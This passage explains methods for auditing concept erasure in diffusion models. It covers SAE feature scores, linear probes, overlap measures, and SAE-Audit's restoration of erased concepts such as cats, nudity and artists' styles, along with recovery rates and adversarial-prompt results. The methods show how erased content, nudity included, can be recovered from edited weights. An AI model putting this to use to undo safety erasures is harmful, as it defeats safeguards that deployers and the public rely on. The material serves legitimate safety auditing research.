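$$A=\frac{|\mu_N|}{\sigma_N+\epsilon},\qquad R=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{sign}(\mu_N)\,\mu_E}{|\mu_N|+\epsilon},\,0,\,1\right).$$

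Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Specificity, $A$, is high if the feature reliably distinguishes cats from dogs in the original model. Persistence, $R$, is the share of that contrast that remains after the edit. Two invented features show how the scores work.

| | Whiskers | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|
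| Original model, cat and dog prompts | 5.0 and 1.0 | 3.5 and 0.5 |
| Mean contrast $\mu_N$ | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation $\sigma_N$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Specificity $A$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Edited model, cat and dog prompts | 1.4 and 1.0 | 3.2 and 0.5 |
| Mean contrast $\mu_E$ | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Persistence $R$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $A(1-R)$, high for suppressed features | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| $AR$, high for persisting features | 0.2 | 1.35 |

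The edit has suppressed the whisker feature and left the ear feature almost intact. If many other features were similarly intact, the edited model would still distinguish cats from dogs in much the same way as before, even though its pictures contain no cats.

A low persistence score can be misleading because it measures a difference between two prompts. Suppose the edited model draws a dog when asked for a cat. A feature for floppy ears might have averaged 0.5 on cat prompts and 4.5 on dog prompts in the original model, a contrast of −4. After the edit it averages 4.5 on both, so the contrast and $R$ are both zero. Because $A$ uses the absolute size of the contrast, this feature ranks high among the suppressed ones even though it has become more active on cat prompts. Shi and colleagues note that $R=0$ covers both vanished and reversed contrasts and doesn't necessarily mean the feature is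 inactive. An auditor should check all four averages, as in the table, before calling a feature suppressed.

Averaging over steps can also hide that a feature still responds fully in the early steps, when the layout forms. For example, if a feature is normally equally active at every step, but after the edit keeps its full response for only the first fifth of the steps and then stops, its persistence is 0.2. The SAE's limit of 32 active features per position can exaggerate a loss, because a feature that weakens slightly and slips from 32nd to 33rd place drops to zero.

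### Scores for a whole edit

*Concept Acupuncturist* proposes two scores that rate an edit as a whole. Both compare the model's features before and after the edit, on prompts that contain the concept and on prompts that don't.

The feature overlap score uses lists of the $K$ most active features. Let $r_c$ be the share of the list that stays the same on prompts with the concept, and $r_{\neg c}$ the share that stays the same on other prompts. A precise edit should make $r_c$ small and $r_{\neg c}$ large, so the score is

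$$\text{FO}=\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}.$$

Suppose $K=20$ and an edit that targets churches keeps 4 of the top 20 features on church prompts and 18 of the top 20 on other prompts. Then $r_c=0.2$, $r_{\neg c}=0.9$, and the score is 0.85.

The feature activation correlation score has the same form but replaces the two shares with cosine similarities between the average feature values before and after the edit, so it also reflects changes in the relative strength of features that stay on the list. It does not detect a uniform change, since halving every feature value leaves the cosine at 1.

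The paper applies both scores to four methods on SDXL-Turbo. ConceptPrune zeroes weights linked to the concept. ConceptACP, the paper's own method, suppresses the concept's SAE features in one cross-attention block, records the resulting output, and trains the block to produce that output without the suppression. The figures below are averages over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes.

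| Method | Concept absent, ordinary prompts | Feature overlap score | Activation correlation score | Recovery rate, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.5% | – | – | 31.1% |
| ESD | 28.2% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 31.3% |
| UCE | 31.7% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 17.9% |
| ConceptPrune | 45.0% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 8.3% |
| ConceptACP | 69.1% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 12.9% |

(The pictures took four denoising steps. The adversarial prompts come from a search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a search on SDXL-Turbo itself might do better.)

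ConceptACP gets the best internal scores by a wide margin. *Concept Acupuncturist* uses them as evidence that the method is precise, though it concedes that they may favour SAE-based methods. The more specific problem is that ConceptACP trains a block to match targets built from certain SAE features. The scores then use the corresponding SAE to measure features in the same block, so high values mostly confirm that the training worked.

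The results for the other methods are a fairer test of the scores, and they are discouraging. ESD ranks second on both scores, although its models produce the erased concepts more often than those of any other method. Only 1.1 percent of its pictures were free of Van Gogh's style, compared with 7.7 percent for the original model, yet the edit scored 0.68 and 0.73 for that style. UCE removed the style from 52.6 percent of pictures but scored lower, at 0.60 and 0.56. Evidently, either the features that ESD changed weren't the ones that determine whether a picture looks like a Van Gogh, or other features produced the style in their place. ESD's highest scores, 0.93 and 0.97, were for removing parachutes, but that model's pictures had become dense, abstract and cartoonish.

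A combined score near 0.5 is also ambiguous. An edit that changes nothing ($r_c=r_{\neg c}=1$) scores 0.5, and so does one that replaces every top feature on every prompt ($r_c=r_{\neg c}=0$). *Concept Acupuncturist* interprets UCE's scores as limited erasure with little effect on other content, but reports that ConceptPrune, whose scores are similar, disturbed features on unrelated prompts. The combined score can't distinguish these cases, so an auditor should report $r_c$ and $r_{\neg c}$ separately.

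### Linear probes

An SAE takes some effort to train, and an auditor who only wants to know whether activations contain a concept could instead use a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation $h$ and converts it to a probability, $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$. The probe needs labelled examples but no dictionary.

In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) compared probes on cross-attention activations with probes on text embeddings. They used the comparison to motivate an erasure method that takes its directions from activations. For each of nine artists, characters and celebrities, they trained both kinds of probe on six short prompts that name the concept, such as "painting by" followed by the artist. The negative examples were the same phrases with nine other names. They tested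 the probes on longer, more natural prompts for the concept and measured recall, the share of these prompts that each probe recognized.

| Probe input | Artists | Characters | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 10.7% | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| Cross-attention activations | 58.8% | 68.8% | 70.0% |

The activation probe still outperformed the text probe without its much larger set of training vectors, which came from running each prompt with ten starting latents for ten steps. When Moon and colleagues built the activation basis from only six vectors, average recall was 64 percent, against 12 percent for text. They attribute the difference to the fact that a cross-attention activation also depends on the picture forming in the latent, while a prompt's embedding is the same at every step.

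This is a good reason for auditors to read activations rather than text embeddings, but the experiment doesn't show that the probe is a good detector. The comparison reports recall, which counts only prompts that contain the concept, but no false-alarm rate. A probe that flagged every prompt would reach 100 percent recall. Moon and colleagues say the comparison measures how well directions learned from short prompts transfer to longer ones, not a detector's accuracy. They also ran the probes only on the original model.

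A probe trained on the original model detects the concept along a single direction, so an edit that shifts activations along that direction can make the probe fail without removing the concept. An auditor can train a new probe on the edited model, but its success may not show that the concept remains. If the edited model draws an empty pavement for "cat" and a dog for "dog", a probe can separate the two prompts perfectly by detecting the dog. A contrast between SAE features has the same weakness, although an auditor can see which features produce it and look at the pictures that activate them. Moon and colleagues' comparison includes no SAE features, so it doesn't show whether training a dictionary improves detection enough to justify the extra effort.

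### Why related concepts need measuring too

A drop in cat features could also mean that the edit damaged everything that resembles a cat. How likely this is depends on how much concepts overlap inside the model. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They ran 50 prompts per concept and recorded the average cross-attention output in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through denoising. They count a dog activation as shared if it is at least as close to some activation from a related concept, such as "puppy" or "labrador", as two dog activations typically are to each other. The overlap coefficient is the fraction of activations that are shared.

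The table compares the coefficient with the damage that STEREO, one of the strongest erasure methods, did to related concepts.

| Erased concept | Overlap coefficient | Related concepts still drawn after STEREO (original model = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |

None of the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues tested both removed the target from more than 90 percent of pictures and kept related concepts above 80 on this scale. After AdvUnlearn, unrelated concepts scored 99.4 and related ones 71.5. Activations follow the same pattern. Erasing horses with TRUST, a method that fine-tunes selected neurons, changed activations by an average of 15.8 on horse prompts, 8.8 on related prompts and 3.1 on unrelated ones. An auditor who measured only horse and unrelated prompts would think the edit was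 more selective than it was.

Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on this side effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, $\kappa$ the true overlap, and $L$ a limit on how quickly the chance of drawing the target can change as the activation moves. Erasure then has to move the target's activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Since other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of that region, the average movement $\gamma$ on their prompts must satisfy

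$$\gamma\ge\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

The measurements are more convincing than the proof, which assumes that two prompts with the same activation at this one layer produce the target equally often. Under that assumption, a donkey prompt with the same activation as a horse prompt would already have to produce horses as often as the horse prompt does.

The measurements also have limits. Four of the five targets are animals, and the castle's coefficient rises from 0.27 to 0.77 when measured at step 10 instead of step 25. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking of concepts, which is more stable than the values. They added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, and found that the average preservation of related concepts across four methods fell as overlap rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. Styles, identities and harmful content remain untested, so it is unknown how much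 a concept such as nudity overlaps with legitimate related concepts, although this would matter more than the overlap between horses and donkeys.

Pairing cat prompts with dog prompts removes the features that the two animals share, so the remaining features are more specific to cats. However, this can also hide damage to the shared features. If an edit destroys the fur feature for both animals, that feature's contrast is near zero both before and after the edit, so neither specificity nor persistence detects the loss. An auditor can detect it by comparing the dog prompts' features before and after the edit. The $r_{\neg c}$ part of the feature overlap score makes this kind of comparison, but when the removed concept is an object, its prompts contain other objects in general rather than the most closely related ones.

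### The same seed leads to different pictures

Diverging latents also complicate the comparison of features across models. Both models start from the same noise, but their first noise predictions differ slightly, so each receives a slightly different latent at the next step, and the differences grow. By the middle of the process, the original model is working on a half-formed cat and the edited model perhaps on an empty street. Cat features will be weak in the edited model because there is no cat in its latent, so measuring persistence this way partly duplicates what the auditor can see in the finished pictures.

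Shi and colleagues checked how much the models' different generation paths matter for cats erased with UCE. At each step, they gave the original and edited models the same latent (taken from the original model), step number and text, then recalculated the scores. The features selected earlier were still strongly suppressed, with median persistence of 0.10, 0.03 and 0.13 in the three blocks, so the different paths can't fully explain the weaker response.

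However, the check selected largely different features. Of the ten most suppressed features in each block, both procedures selected the same two, two and four. The combined lists therefore share 8 of 52 distinct features, an overlap of $8/52=0.154$. This is far more than chance would produce, since each dictionary has at least 1,280 features and two random choices of ten from one dictionary would share fewer than 0.1 on average. But the agreement is too weak to support claims about which particular features the edit suppressed. The correlations across the full rankings were also low, at 0.28 to 0.31.

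The low persistence values also come from features that Shi and colleagues selected because the edit suppressed them. Features that respond to the half-formed cat in the latent, whatever the prompt contains, could keep their full strength under identical inputs and be left out of this selection. These features matter most to an auditor because they could help complete a cat that some other input had started. An auditor could look for them directly by listing the features with the highest $AR$ under identical inputs. The published check covers one concept and one erasure method, so nobody yet knows how much the two procedures differ for other concepts and methods.

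### What the original model's dictionary can miss

An SAE trained on the original model can miss a concept that the edited model represents in a new direction. For example, suppose each activation is a vector of three numbers, the original model represents cats along $(1,0,0)$, and the SAE's dictionary contains only $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. If the edited model instead represents cats along $(0,0,1)$ with a strength of 4, both features are zero. Persistence is therefore zero, although the activations for cat and dog prompts may differ as much as before.

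*Concept Acupuncturist* defends the use of a fixed dictionary by citing Surkov and colleagues' finding that SAE features carry over between Stable Diffusion XL and SDXL-Turbo. This suggests that features can survive ordinary retraining, but SDXL-Turbo wasn't trained to stop showing a concept. An erasure method changes the same representations that the auditor wants to read. SAE-Audit's intervention avoids part of this problem by passing on unchanged whatever the SAE can't reconstruct, but that doesn't help when the auditor is only reading features.

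As a simple safeguard, the auditor can also measure the difference between cat and dog prompts in the raw activations. If the length of this difference is nearly the same in both models but the feature contrasts have collapsed, the edited model is distinguishing the prompts in a way the dictionary doesn't capture. It could have a new representation of cats, or the difference may only reflect a dog in one picture and no animal in the other. Adding a third prompt for the same scene with no animal would help separate these cases. If the edited model's activations for "cat" match those for the empty scene, that block holds no visible trace of the cat. If they differ from both the empty scene and the dog in a consistent direction, the original dictionary missed something, and the auditor can train a second SAE on the edited model to examine it.

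## Putting the original model's features back into an edited model

The second half of SAE-Audit tests whether restoring the feature responses that an edit weakened would make the edited model draw a cat again. Reading features can identify the weakened responses but can't show the effect of restoring them. While the edited model generates a picture, Shi and colleagues add feature values from the original model to the edited model's activations and check whether the concept reappears. They keep the prompt, starting noise and weights the same.

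A similar restoration test already existed for image classifiers. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, took classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as birds, and showed each picture to both the original and the edited classifier. For every selected feature $j$, they moved the edited model's value towards the original model's:

$$\hat z_j=z^E_j+\alpha\,(z^N_j-z^E_j).$$

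Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would copy the original value. They used 10, which overshoots it. This raised accuracy on the missing class above 80 percent at one or more layers for eight of twelve unlearning methods. But the added values came from the same picture the classifier had to label. SAE-Audit supplies less information because it adds the same direction for every test prompt and seed.

### One fixed direction per concept

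Shi and colleagues use three of each concept's five kinds of scene to build the direction, one to choose how strongly to add it, and one for the final test. They use the same ten seeds throughout, so the test covers new scenes but not new seeds. They require at least 80 usable cases for each combination of concept and erasure method, including at least 16 for choosing the strength and at least 16 for the test.

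Of the 78 combinations, 67 met this requirement. Seven of the other 11 involve SPEED, an erasure method that here changed only the value matrices of cross-attention. Models edited with SPEED often still generated the concept from ordinary prompts, so the erasure had failed before the restoration test.

In each of three blocks, each audit selects the ten features with the highest $A(1-R)$, the score for features that the edit suppressed. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean contrast of selected feature $i$ between cat and dog prompts in the original model. The vector $\pi$ contains $\mu_i$ for each selected feature and zero for the rest.

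The SAE reads normalized activations $\tilde h=(h-m)/s$, where $m$ and $s$ are fixed averages and spreads for each number in the activation. At every denoising step and image position, the program encodes $\tilde h$ as feature values $z$, adds $\alpha\pi$ and decodes the sum. It then adds back the part of the activation that the SAE couldn't reconstruct:

$$\tilde h'=D(z+\alpha\pi)+[\tilde h-D(z)].$$

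The decoder $D$ multiplies by the dictionary $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds a constant, so $D(z+\alpha\pi)=D(z)+\alpha W_{\text{dec}}\pi$. The two $D(z)$ terms cancel, which leaves $\tilde h'=\tilde h+\alpha W_{\text{dec}}\pi$. Undoing the normalization gives

$$h'=h+\alpha\,s\odot(W_{\text{dec}}\pi),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number.

Suppose activations have two numbers, the only selected feature is the invented whisker feature with a mean contrast of 4, and its direction is $(0.6,0.8)$. Then $W_{\text{dec}}\pi=(2.4,3.2)$. With $s=(1,0.5)$ and $\alpha=2$, the program adds $(4.8,3.2)$ to every activation in the block, at every image position and every step. This calculation no longer uses the encoder, and the SAE contributes only the choice of direction.

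If researchers don't add back the unreconstructed part, they could mistake an effect of the SAE's errors for an effect of the selected features. In an earlier version of the procedure, Shi and colleagues passed the edited model's activations through the SAE and back without adding anything, and between 16 and 34 percent of pictures from a UCE model showed the erased cat. When they varied one SAE's explained variance from 47 to 78 percent, recovery stayed between 77 and 89 percent with the correction but ranged from 36 to 95 percent without it.

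### Choosing the strength and the control

A strength of $\alpha=1$ adds the average contrast between cat and dog prompts. This average includes background positions, so the contrast on the animal may be much larger. Shi and colleagues try seven strengths from 0.5 to 32 on the validation scenes and keep the one with the highest average detector score. In a large subset of the audits, all the successful ones used a strength of at least 8, and many used the maximum of 32, so a higher strength might have recovered more.

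Such high strengths could push activations outside the model's normal range, as the large negative multipliers in SAeUron do. In the same subset, only 0.4 percent of the changed values fell outside the edited model's usual range, compared with 0.2 percent without the intervention. Each value was checked separately, so the check could miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

The matched random control assigns the same values, in shuffled order, to ten other features in each block and uses the strength chosen for the real direction. Shi and colleagues count a combination as recovered if the real direction's detector scores are significantly higher than the control's and its recovery rate is at least 20 percentage points higher.

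### Objects and nudity return more often than styles

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, thirteen concepts and six erasure methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure. In the tested models, every method except ESD-u had changed only cross-attention. Shi and colleagues ran every audit twice, once with each of their rankings of blocks. The consistency ranking orders blocks by how consistently they respond to the concept, and the relative-size ranking orders them by the relative size of that response.

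| Concepts | Combinations tested | Recovered, consistency ranking | Recovered, relative-size ranking | Recovered, at least one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, bicycle, truck, fire hydrant | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Van Gogh, Monet, Seurat, Kirchner | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Pikachu, ASICS logo, Stormtrooper, Spider-Man | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, compared with 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted concepts. The two exceptions among objects and nudity were cats and fire hydrants erased with ESD-u. Cats returned in 62 to 81 percent of test pictures from the other five methods. Monet's style never returned, and Pikachu returned in at most 25 percent of pictures.

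The total of 40 is somewhat inflated because each combination had two chances to pass on the same test scenes. The difference between the rankings shows how much an audit depends on where it intervenes. For styles, the blocks selected by consistency always included the U-Net's first block, and the audits recovered nothing. The blocks selected by relative size were in the expanding half, and all five Seurat combinations passed. Audits using relative size also recovered five concepts from ESD-u models, where those using consistency had recovered none. Changing the ranking also changes the SAEs, features and strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blocks.

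In a more direct experiment, Shi and colleagues copied the original model's complete activations into the blocks chosen by the consistency ranking, at every step, for five combinations of concept and removal method. This restored cats and nudity in ESD-x models and cats in a UCE model. It failed for Van Gogh under ESD-x and nudity under ESD-u, the same two combinations in which the selected features had failed at those blocks, so no other choice of features could be expected to do better at those blocks. With the blocks from the relative-size ranking, however, the features restored nudity in 48 percent of pictures from the ESD-u model.

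A straight direction may also suit some concepts poorly. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in image generators, the activations for successive values of many attributes lie along a curve. It models them as $x_k\approx b+\gamma(t_k)$, where $b$ is the content the pictures share and $\gamma$ is the curve. If a fixed direction starts along the curve, increasing its strength moves the activations off the curve. This could explain some of the failures with styles and characters, but SAE-Audit doesn't test this explanation.

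Recovery also depends on when the direction is added. When Shi and colleagues added it only during the first half of the denoising steps, average recovery fell from 24 to 19 percent. Adding it only during the second half gave 9 percent. This fits the finding that early steps set the layout. For Seurat's style, adding it in the second half usually worked better, and in one ESD-x audit recovery was 88 percent with the second half alone and 6 percent with the first.

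Low recovery in this test is weak evidence that a concept was deleted. A learned-embedding test, which trained on 25 pictures of each concept, recovered 56 of the 67 combinations. These included Van Gogh's and Kirchner's styles, which the fixed direction failed to recover with either ranking.

### What the SAE adds

Since the intervention is only a constant vector, an auditor could get one without training an SAE. The usual way is to average activations over examples with the concept and subtract the average over examples without it:

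$$w=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h-\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h.$$

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting concepts in two Gemma language models and of steering the models' text towards them. The mean-difference direction did better than SAE features on both tasks, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the text best. *SHIFT* (2026) uses mean differences to steer transformer image generators, with prompt pairs such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style".

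Shi and colleagues compared several directions on all 67 combinations. One alternative selects features by the importance score that Cywiński and Deja developed for SAeUron, then adds the original model's values for them instead of suppressing them. The others use the features with the largest contrast, the plain mean difference, the direction of a linear probe, or the features of a different concept. The table gives recovery rates with the relative-size ranking.

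| Added direction | All | Objects | Nudity | Styles | Copyrighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit's suppressed features | 40% | 68% | 66% | 24% | 17% |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's score | 35% | 62% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Features with the largest contrast | 22% | 57% | 5% | 8% | 0% |
| Mean difference, no SAE | 20% | 20% | 18% | 37% | 4% |
| Linear probe, no SAE | 5% | 7% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
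| Features of a different concept | 4% | 4% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Random features | 2% | 4% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

(The researchers scaled the last four directions to the same length as SAE-Audit's. The random figures are averages over 16 draws.)

For objects and nudity, the SAE clearly helps. A mean difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of pictures, and selecting 30 features seems to remove parts that interfere. For styles, the mean difference works better. It restored Monet's style in 88 percent of pictures from an ESD-u model, while SAE-Audit restored it in none. A painting style may involve many small changes across a picture, which a sparse selection would largely leave out. An auditor checking for an erased artist should therefore try the mean difference first, since it also takes less computation than SAE-Audit, which needs about an hour and a half per combination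 on four A100 GPUs.

Comparing features before and after the edit contributes less than the SAE itself. SAeUron's score needs only the original model, yet it comes within five points of SAE-Audit on average. Most of that gap comes from the five nudity combinations, without which the averages would be about 38 and 36 percent.

SAeUron's score did much better in a later test on 48 new cases of cats erased with UCE. Shi and colleagues chose features from the same SAEs in five ways and matched the length of the added directions. SAeUron's features brought back detectable cats in 21 pictures, compared with 8 for the suppressed features, 2 for features selected by largest contrast, 1 for specificity alone, and 0 for persistence. The detector also found cats in only 21 of the original model's pictures.

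Research on language models supports the same conclusion. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic feature labels used in *AxBench* with labels from forum posts that people had tagged by topic. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. SAE steering then came close to the fine-tuning baseline but still did worse than prompting. A poor result with one set of features can therefore be due to how they were selected as much as to the SAE, so an auditor should try more than one selection method before reporting that a concept didn't return.

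SAE-Audit uses the edited model to select which features to restore, but the plain mean difference uses only the original model. The experiments don't test an SAE-free direction that uses both models, which could be computed by subtracting the edited model's mean difference from the original model's. If this direction worked as well as SAE-Audit on objects, auditors would have little reason to train an SAE for this test, though they might still want one to see what they are adding.

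### Fur without a cat

All these rates depend on concept detectors, which can respond to part of a concept. Among the unsuccessful cat pictures, Shi and colleagues found frames full of fur with no animal, and others with a single eye and a nose at the edge. The detector's cat score rose from 0 to between 0.1 and 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so these pictures don't count as recoveries. But they raise the average score that determines the strength, so the procedure can favour a strength that produces a lot of fur.

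Other concepts show the same problem. Boxy buildings appeared in place of trucks, and Pikachu's ears and eyes appeared on a white animal. Some Van Gogh pictures were almost uniform orange fields. The style classifier had to choose among five labels and gave such brushstroke textures scores of up to 0.93, apparently because no other label fitted. Only an unusually strict threshold of 0.951 kept them out of the results.

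Seurat's style did pass the threshold, and it accounts for all five recovered style combinations. Shi and colleagues rescored the pictures from two of them after adding "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's labels. Recovery fell from 94 to 19 percent for ESD-x and from 78 to 22 percent for UCE. Scores for the original model's Seurat pictures changed much less, falling from 88 to 75 percent in one case and staying at 89 percent in the other. The restored pictures evidently had the coloured dots but lacked other qualities that identify a Seurat. The mean difference's high scores on other styles call for similar caution, because those pictures had the right brushwork but often lacked the composition specified in the prompt.

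To detect pictures in which the concept has displaced everything else, Shi and colleagues compare CLIP embeddings $e$ of three pictures made from the same prompt and noise. These come from the original model ($x_N$), the edited model ($x_E$) and the edited model with the added direction ($x'$):

$$\rho=\frac{\cos(e(x'),e(x_E))}{\cos(e(x_N),e(x_E))}.$$

The original and edited models normally produce pictures that share a scene and differ in the concept, so the similarity between these pictures serves as the benchmark. A recovery counts as preserving the scene if $\rho$ is at least 0.9. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 also beat the random control by 20 points when only scene-preserving recoveries are counted.

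The bicycle results show why this second measure is needed. With the relative-size ranking, bicycles returned in 100 percent of images for all five methods tested, the best result for any concept. But repeated bicycle frames filled the images, and a detector found the person named in the prompt in only 1 percent of them. With the consistency ranking, the detector found the person in 98 percent of images, but bicycles returned in only 3 to 24 percent for four of the five methods.

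The similarity measure doesn't show whether the concept itself is right. All five Seurat combinations pass it, because coloured dots can cover a city without removing it.

### Tests fixed in advance

Shi and colleagues describe their main experiment as exploratory because results on test scenes influenced its design. In an early version they replaced the mean contrast with the median, saw cat recoveries on the test scenes fall from 4 to 1 out of 40, and went back to the mean. They ran the full comparison with the relative-size ranking on scenes they had already inspected. They also settled the scene-preservation rule after looking at 11 audits and changed an eligibility threshold for Kirchner when too few cases qualified. None of these choices is likely to explain the whole difference between 40 percent and 2 percent, but the rates may be too high.

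They therefore ran two smaller tests in which they fixed the direction and strength before generating the test pictures. For one, they used public weights to rebuild the audit of cats erased with UCE, because the original checkpoints and SAEs were no longer available. This test used six new kinds of scene. The other used FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer model, from which they had erased English springers (a dog breed) with a method called Double Projections. Three people also rated a sample of 80 pictures for cats erased with UCE, judging whether a cat was recognizable and whether the rest of the scene matched the prompt.

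| Model | Cats found by the detector | Cat recognized by raters | Cat and scene both right, raters | Springers found by the detector, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 of 48 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 26 of 48 |
| Edited | 0 of 48 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 48 |
| Edited, random features added | 0 of 48 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 48 |
| Edited, selected features added | 7 of 48 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 48 |

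Seven cats out of 48 is a real effect, since neither the edited model nor the random control produced any. But it is only 15 percent, compared with 76 percent for the same concept and erasure method in the main experiment, and it misses the 20-point margin for a recovery. Part of the drop is because the main experiment kept only cases in which the original model had produced a detectable cat, while the new test kept all 48. The original model produced 21 cats in the new test, and the selected features recovered about a third as many, which is still less than half the earlier rate.

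The early version of the audit, which used a much lower strength, recovered cats in 4 of 40 test pictures, while the version used to study the SAE's reconstruction errors recovered them in 77 to 89 percent. Recovery for this one combination therefore depends heavily on the details of the procedure, and a recovery rate means very little unless the auditor also reports the strength, the case filter and the choice of layers.

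The raters' judgments are more favourable. They recognized a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the selected features, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control. In 10 of those 12, the rest of the scene was also right. At least for cats, then, putting the features back can restore the whole animal in the requested scene, not just its fur. The raters also recognized cats in 18 of 20 pictures from the original model, while the detector found them in fewer than half of the original model's pictures in the new test. If the two samples are comparable, the detector's strict threshold misses many cats, and its 7 of 48 is an underestimate. There are no such ratings for the other concepts.

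The FLUX result is much weaker. Three more pictures than the random control is too small a difference to mean much by itself, though the detector's average score was also higher, at 0.142 against 0.107. The edited model scored 0.062 with no added direction, so random features account for more than half of the total increase.

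## What a restored concept does and does not prove

If a model edited to stop drawing cats draws them again during a test, this shows that the model retained the concept only if the test didn't supply it. In SAE-Audit, matched random controls show that the choice of direction matters and not just the size of the disturbance, and human raters confirmed that many of the pictures from one edited model showed cats. But the added direction comes from the original model, which can draw cats, so the test may have supplied information that the edited model no longer contained.

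### What the added direction supplies

The program adds the same vector at every image position and step, so the vector can't specify where the ears go or how the legs join the body. When a recognizable cat appears in a new scene, that arrangement must come from the edited model's own weights. But those weights still encode dogs and much general anatomy. If the vector only describes something like "small furry animal with pointed ears and whiskers", a model that no longer encoded cats could perhaps still draw something that passes for one.

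Shi and colleagues tested whether the cat direction needs the word "cat" in the prompt. They added an early version of the direction for a model edited with ESD-x while that model generated pictures from 40 dog prompts and 40 truck prompts.

| Prompt | Added to the edited model | Prompted object present | Cat present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Nothing | 32 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Dog | Random features | 35 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
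| Dog | Cat direction | 20 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Truck | Nothing | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Truck | Random features | 25 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Truck | Cat direction | 22 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

So the direction does more than reconnect a word to its meaning. On dog prompts the result is close to simple arithmetic, because the direction approximates the average cat activation minus the average dog activation:

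$$\text{dog}+(\text{cat}-\text{dog})=\text{cat}.$$

The dog and cat counts add up to 49 in 40 pictures, so the detectors found both animals in at least nine of them. Those pictures could show two animals, or one dog with some features of a cat. A truck prompt provides no animal to convert, so the model had to produce the whole cat. It did so five times, which slightly favors retained knowledge of cats over a modified dog, but five pictures from one edited model are weak evidence.

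The same problem arises with language models. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, calculated how much information an optimized prompt can carry. An earlier test had found a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to 55 percent on about 1,300 questions with four possible answers. Specifying 55 percent of the answers, at two bits each, takes about $1300\times2\times0.55=1430$ bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about $100\times\log_2 32000\approx1500$ bits, so it could in principle contain those answers. The 1500 bits are only an upper limit, though, and the search for the string had used fewer than ten questions.

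The fine-tuning experiment by Feng and colleagues is more convincing. It used questions about invented authors, written after the language model Phi-1.5 was released, so the model can't have known the answers. Training it on some of the questions still improved its accuracy on others about different authors. A tester who saw the same improvement in a model that had undergone unlearning would probably have attributed it to knowledge the unlearning had missed. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible.

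### Three explanations for the same cat

Shi and colleagues leave three explanations open. The edit may have weakened the model's response to cats, and the direction makes up the shortfall. The edited model may have stopped using a pathway that still works, and the direction may activate that pathway partway along. Or the later layers may construct a cat by combining the information the direction supplies with what the model learned about other animals. In the first two cases, the edit has only suppressed the concept, but in the third, the edited model may hold only part of what it needs to draw a cat.

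*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how an intervention can activate a pathway that a network doesn't normally use. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns a layer's activations into its output, and take two perpendicular directions of length 1. Along the disconnected direction $u$, two inputs have different activations, but $Wu=0$, so the difference has no effect. Along the dormant direction $v$, a difference would affect the output, but the two inputs hardly differ. Now suppose a tester copies the component along $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ from one input to the other. If the inputs differ by $d$ along $u$, the output changes by

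$$W\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}\right)=\frac d2\,Wv.$$

Copying the component along $u$ or $v$ alone would have changed almost nothing. The tester sees an effect and infers a computation that the network doesn't perform.

Copying the layer's complete activation as well is a useful check. If the selected direction has a much larger effect than the complete activation, it may be misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example in which a misleading direction changed the difference between a language model's scores for two answers by 46.7 percent, while the complete activation changed it by only 8 percent. SAE-Audit doesn't show this warning sign for cats. Copying complete activations from the original model restored cats in 89 percent of pictures for ESD-x and 92 percent for UCE, while copying only the selected features in the same blocks restored them in 53 and 76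 percent. However, complete activations also carry more of the original model's information, so this check can't rule out synthesis. A dormant pathway still matters for safety because anyone with the weights can activate it too.

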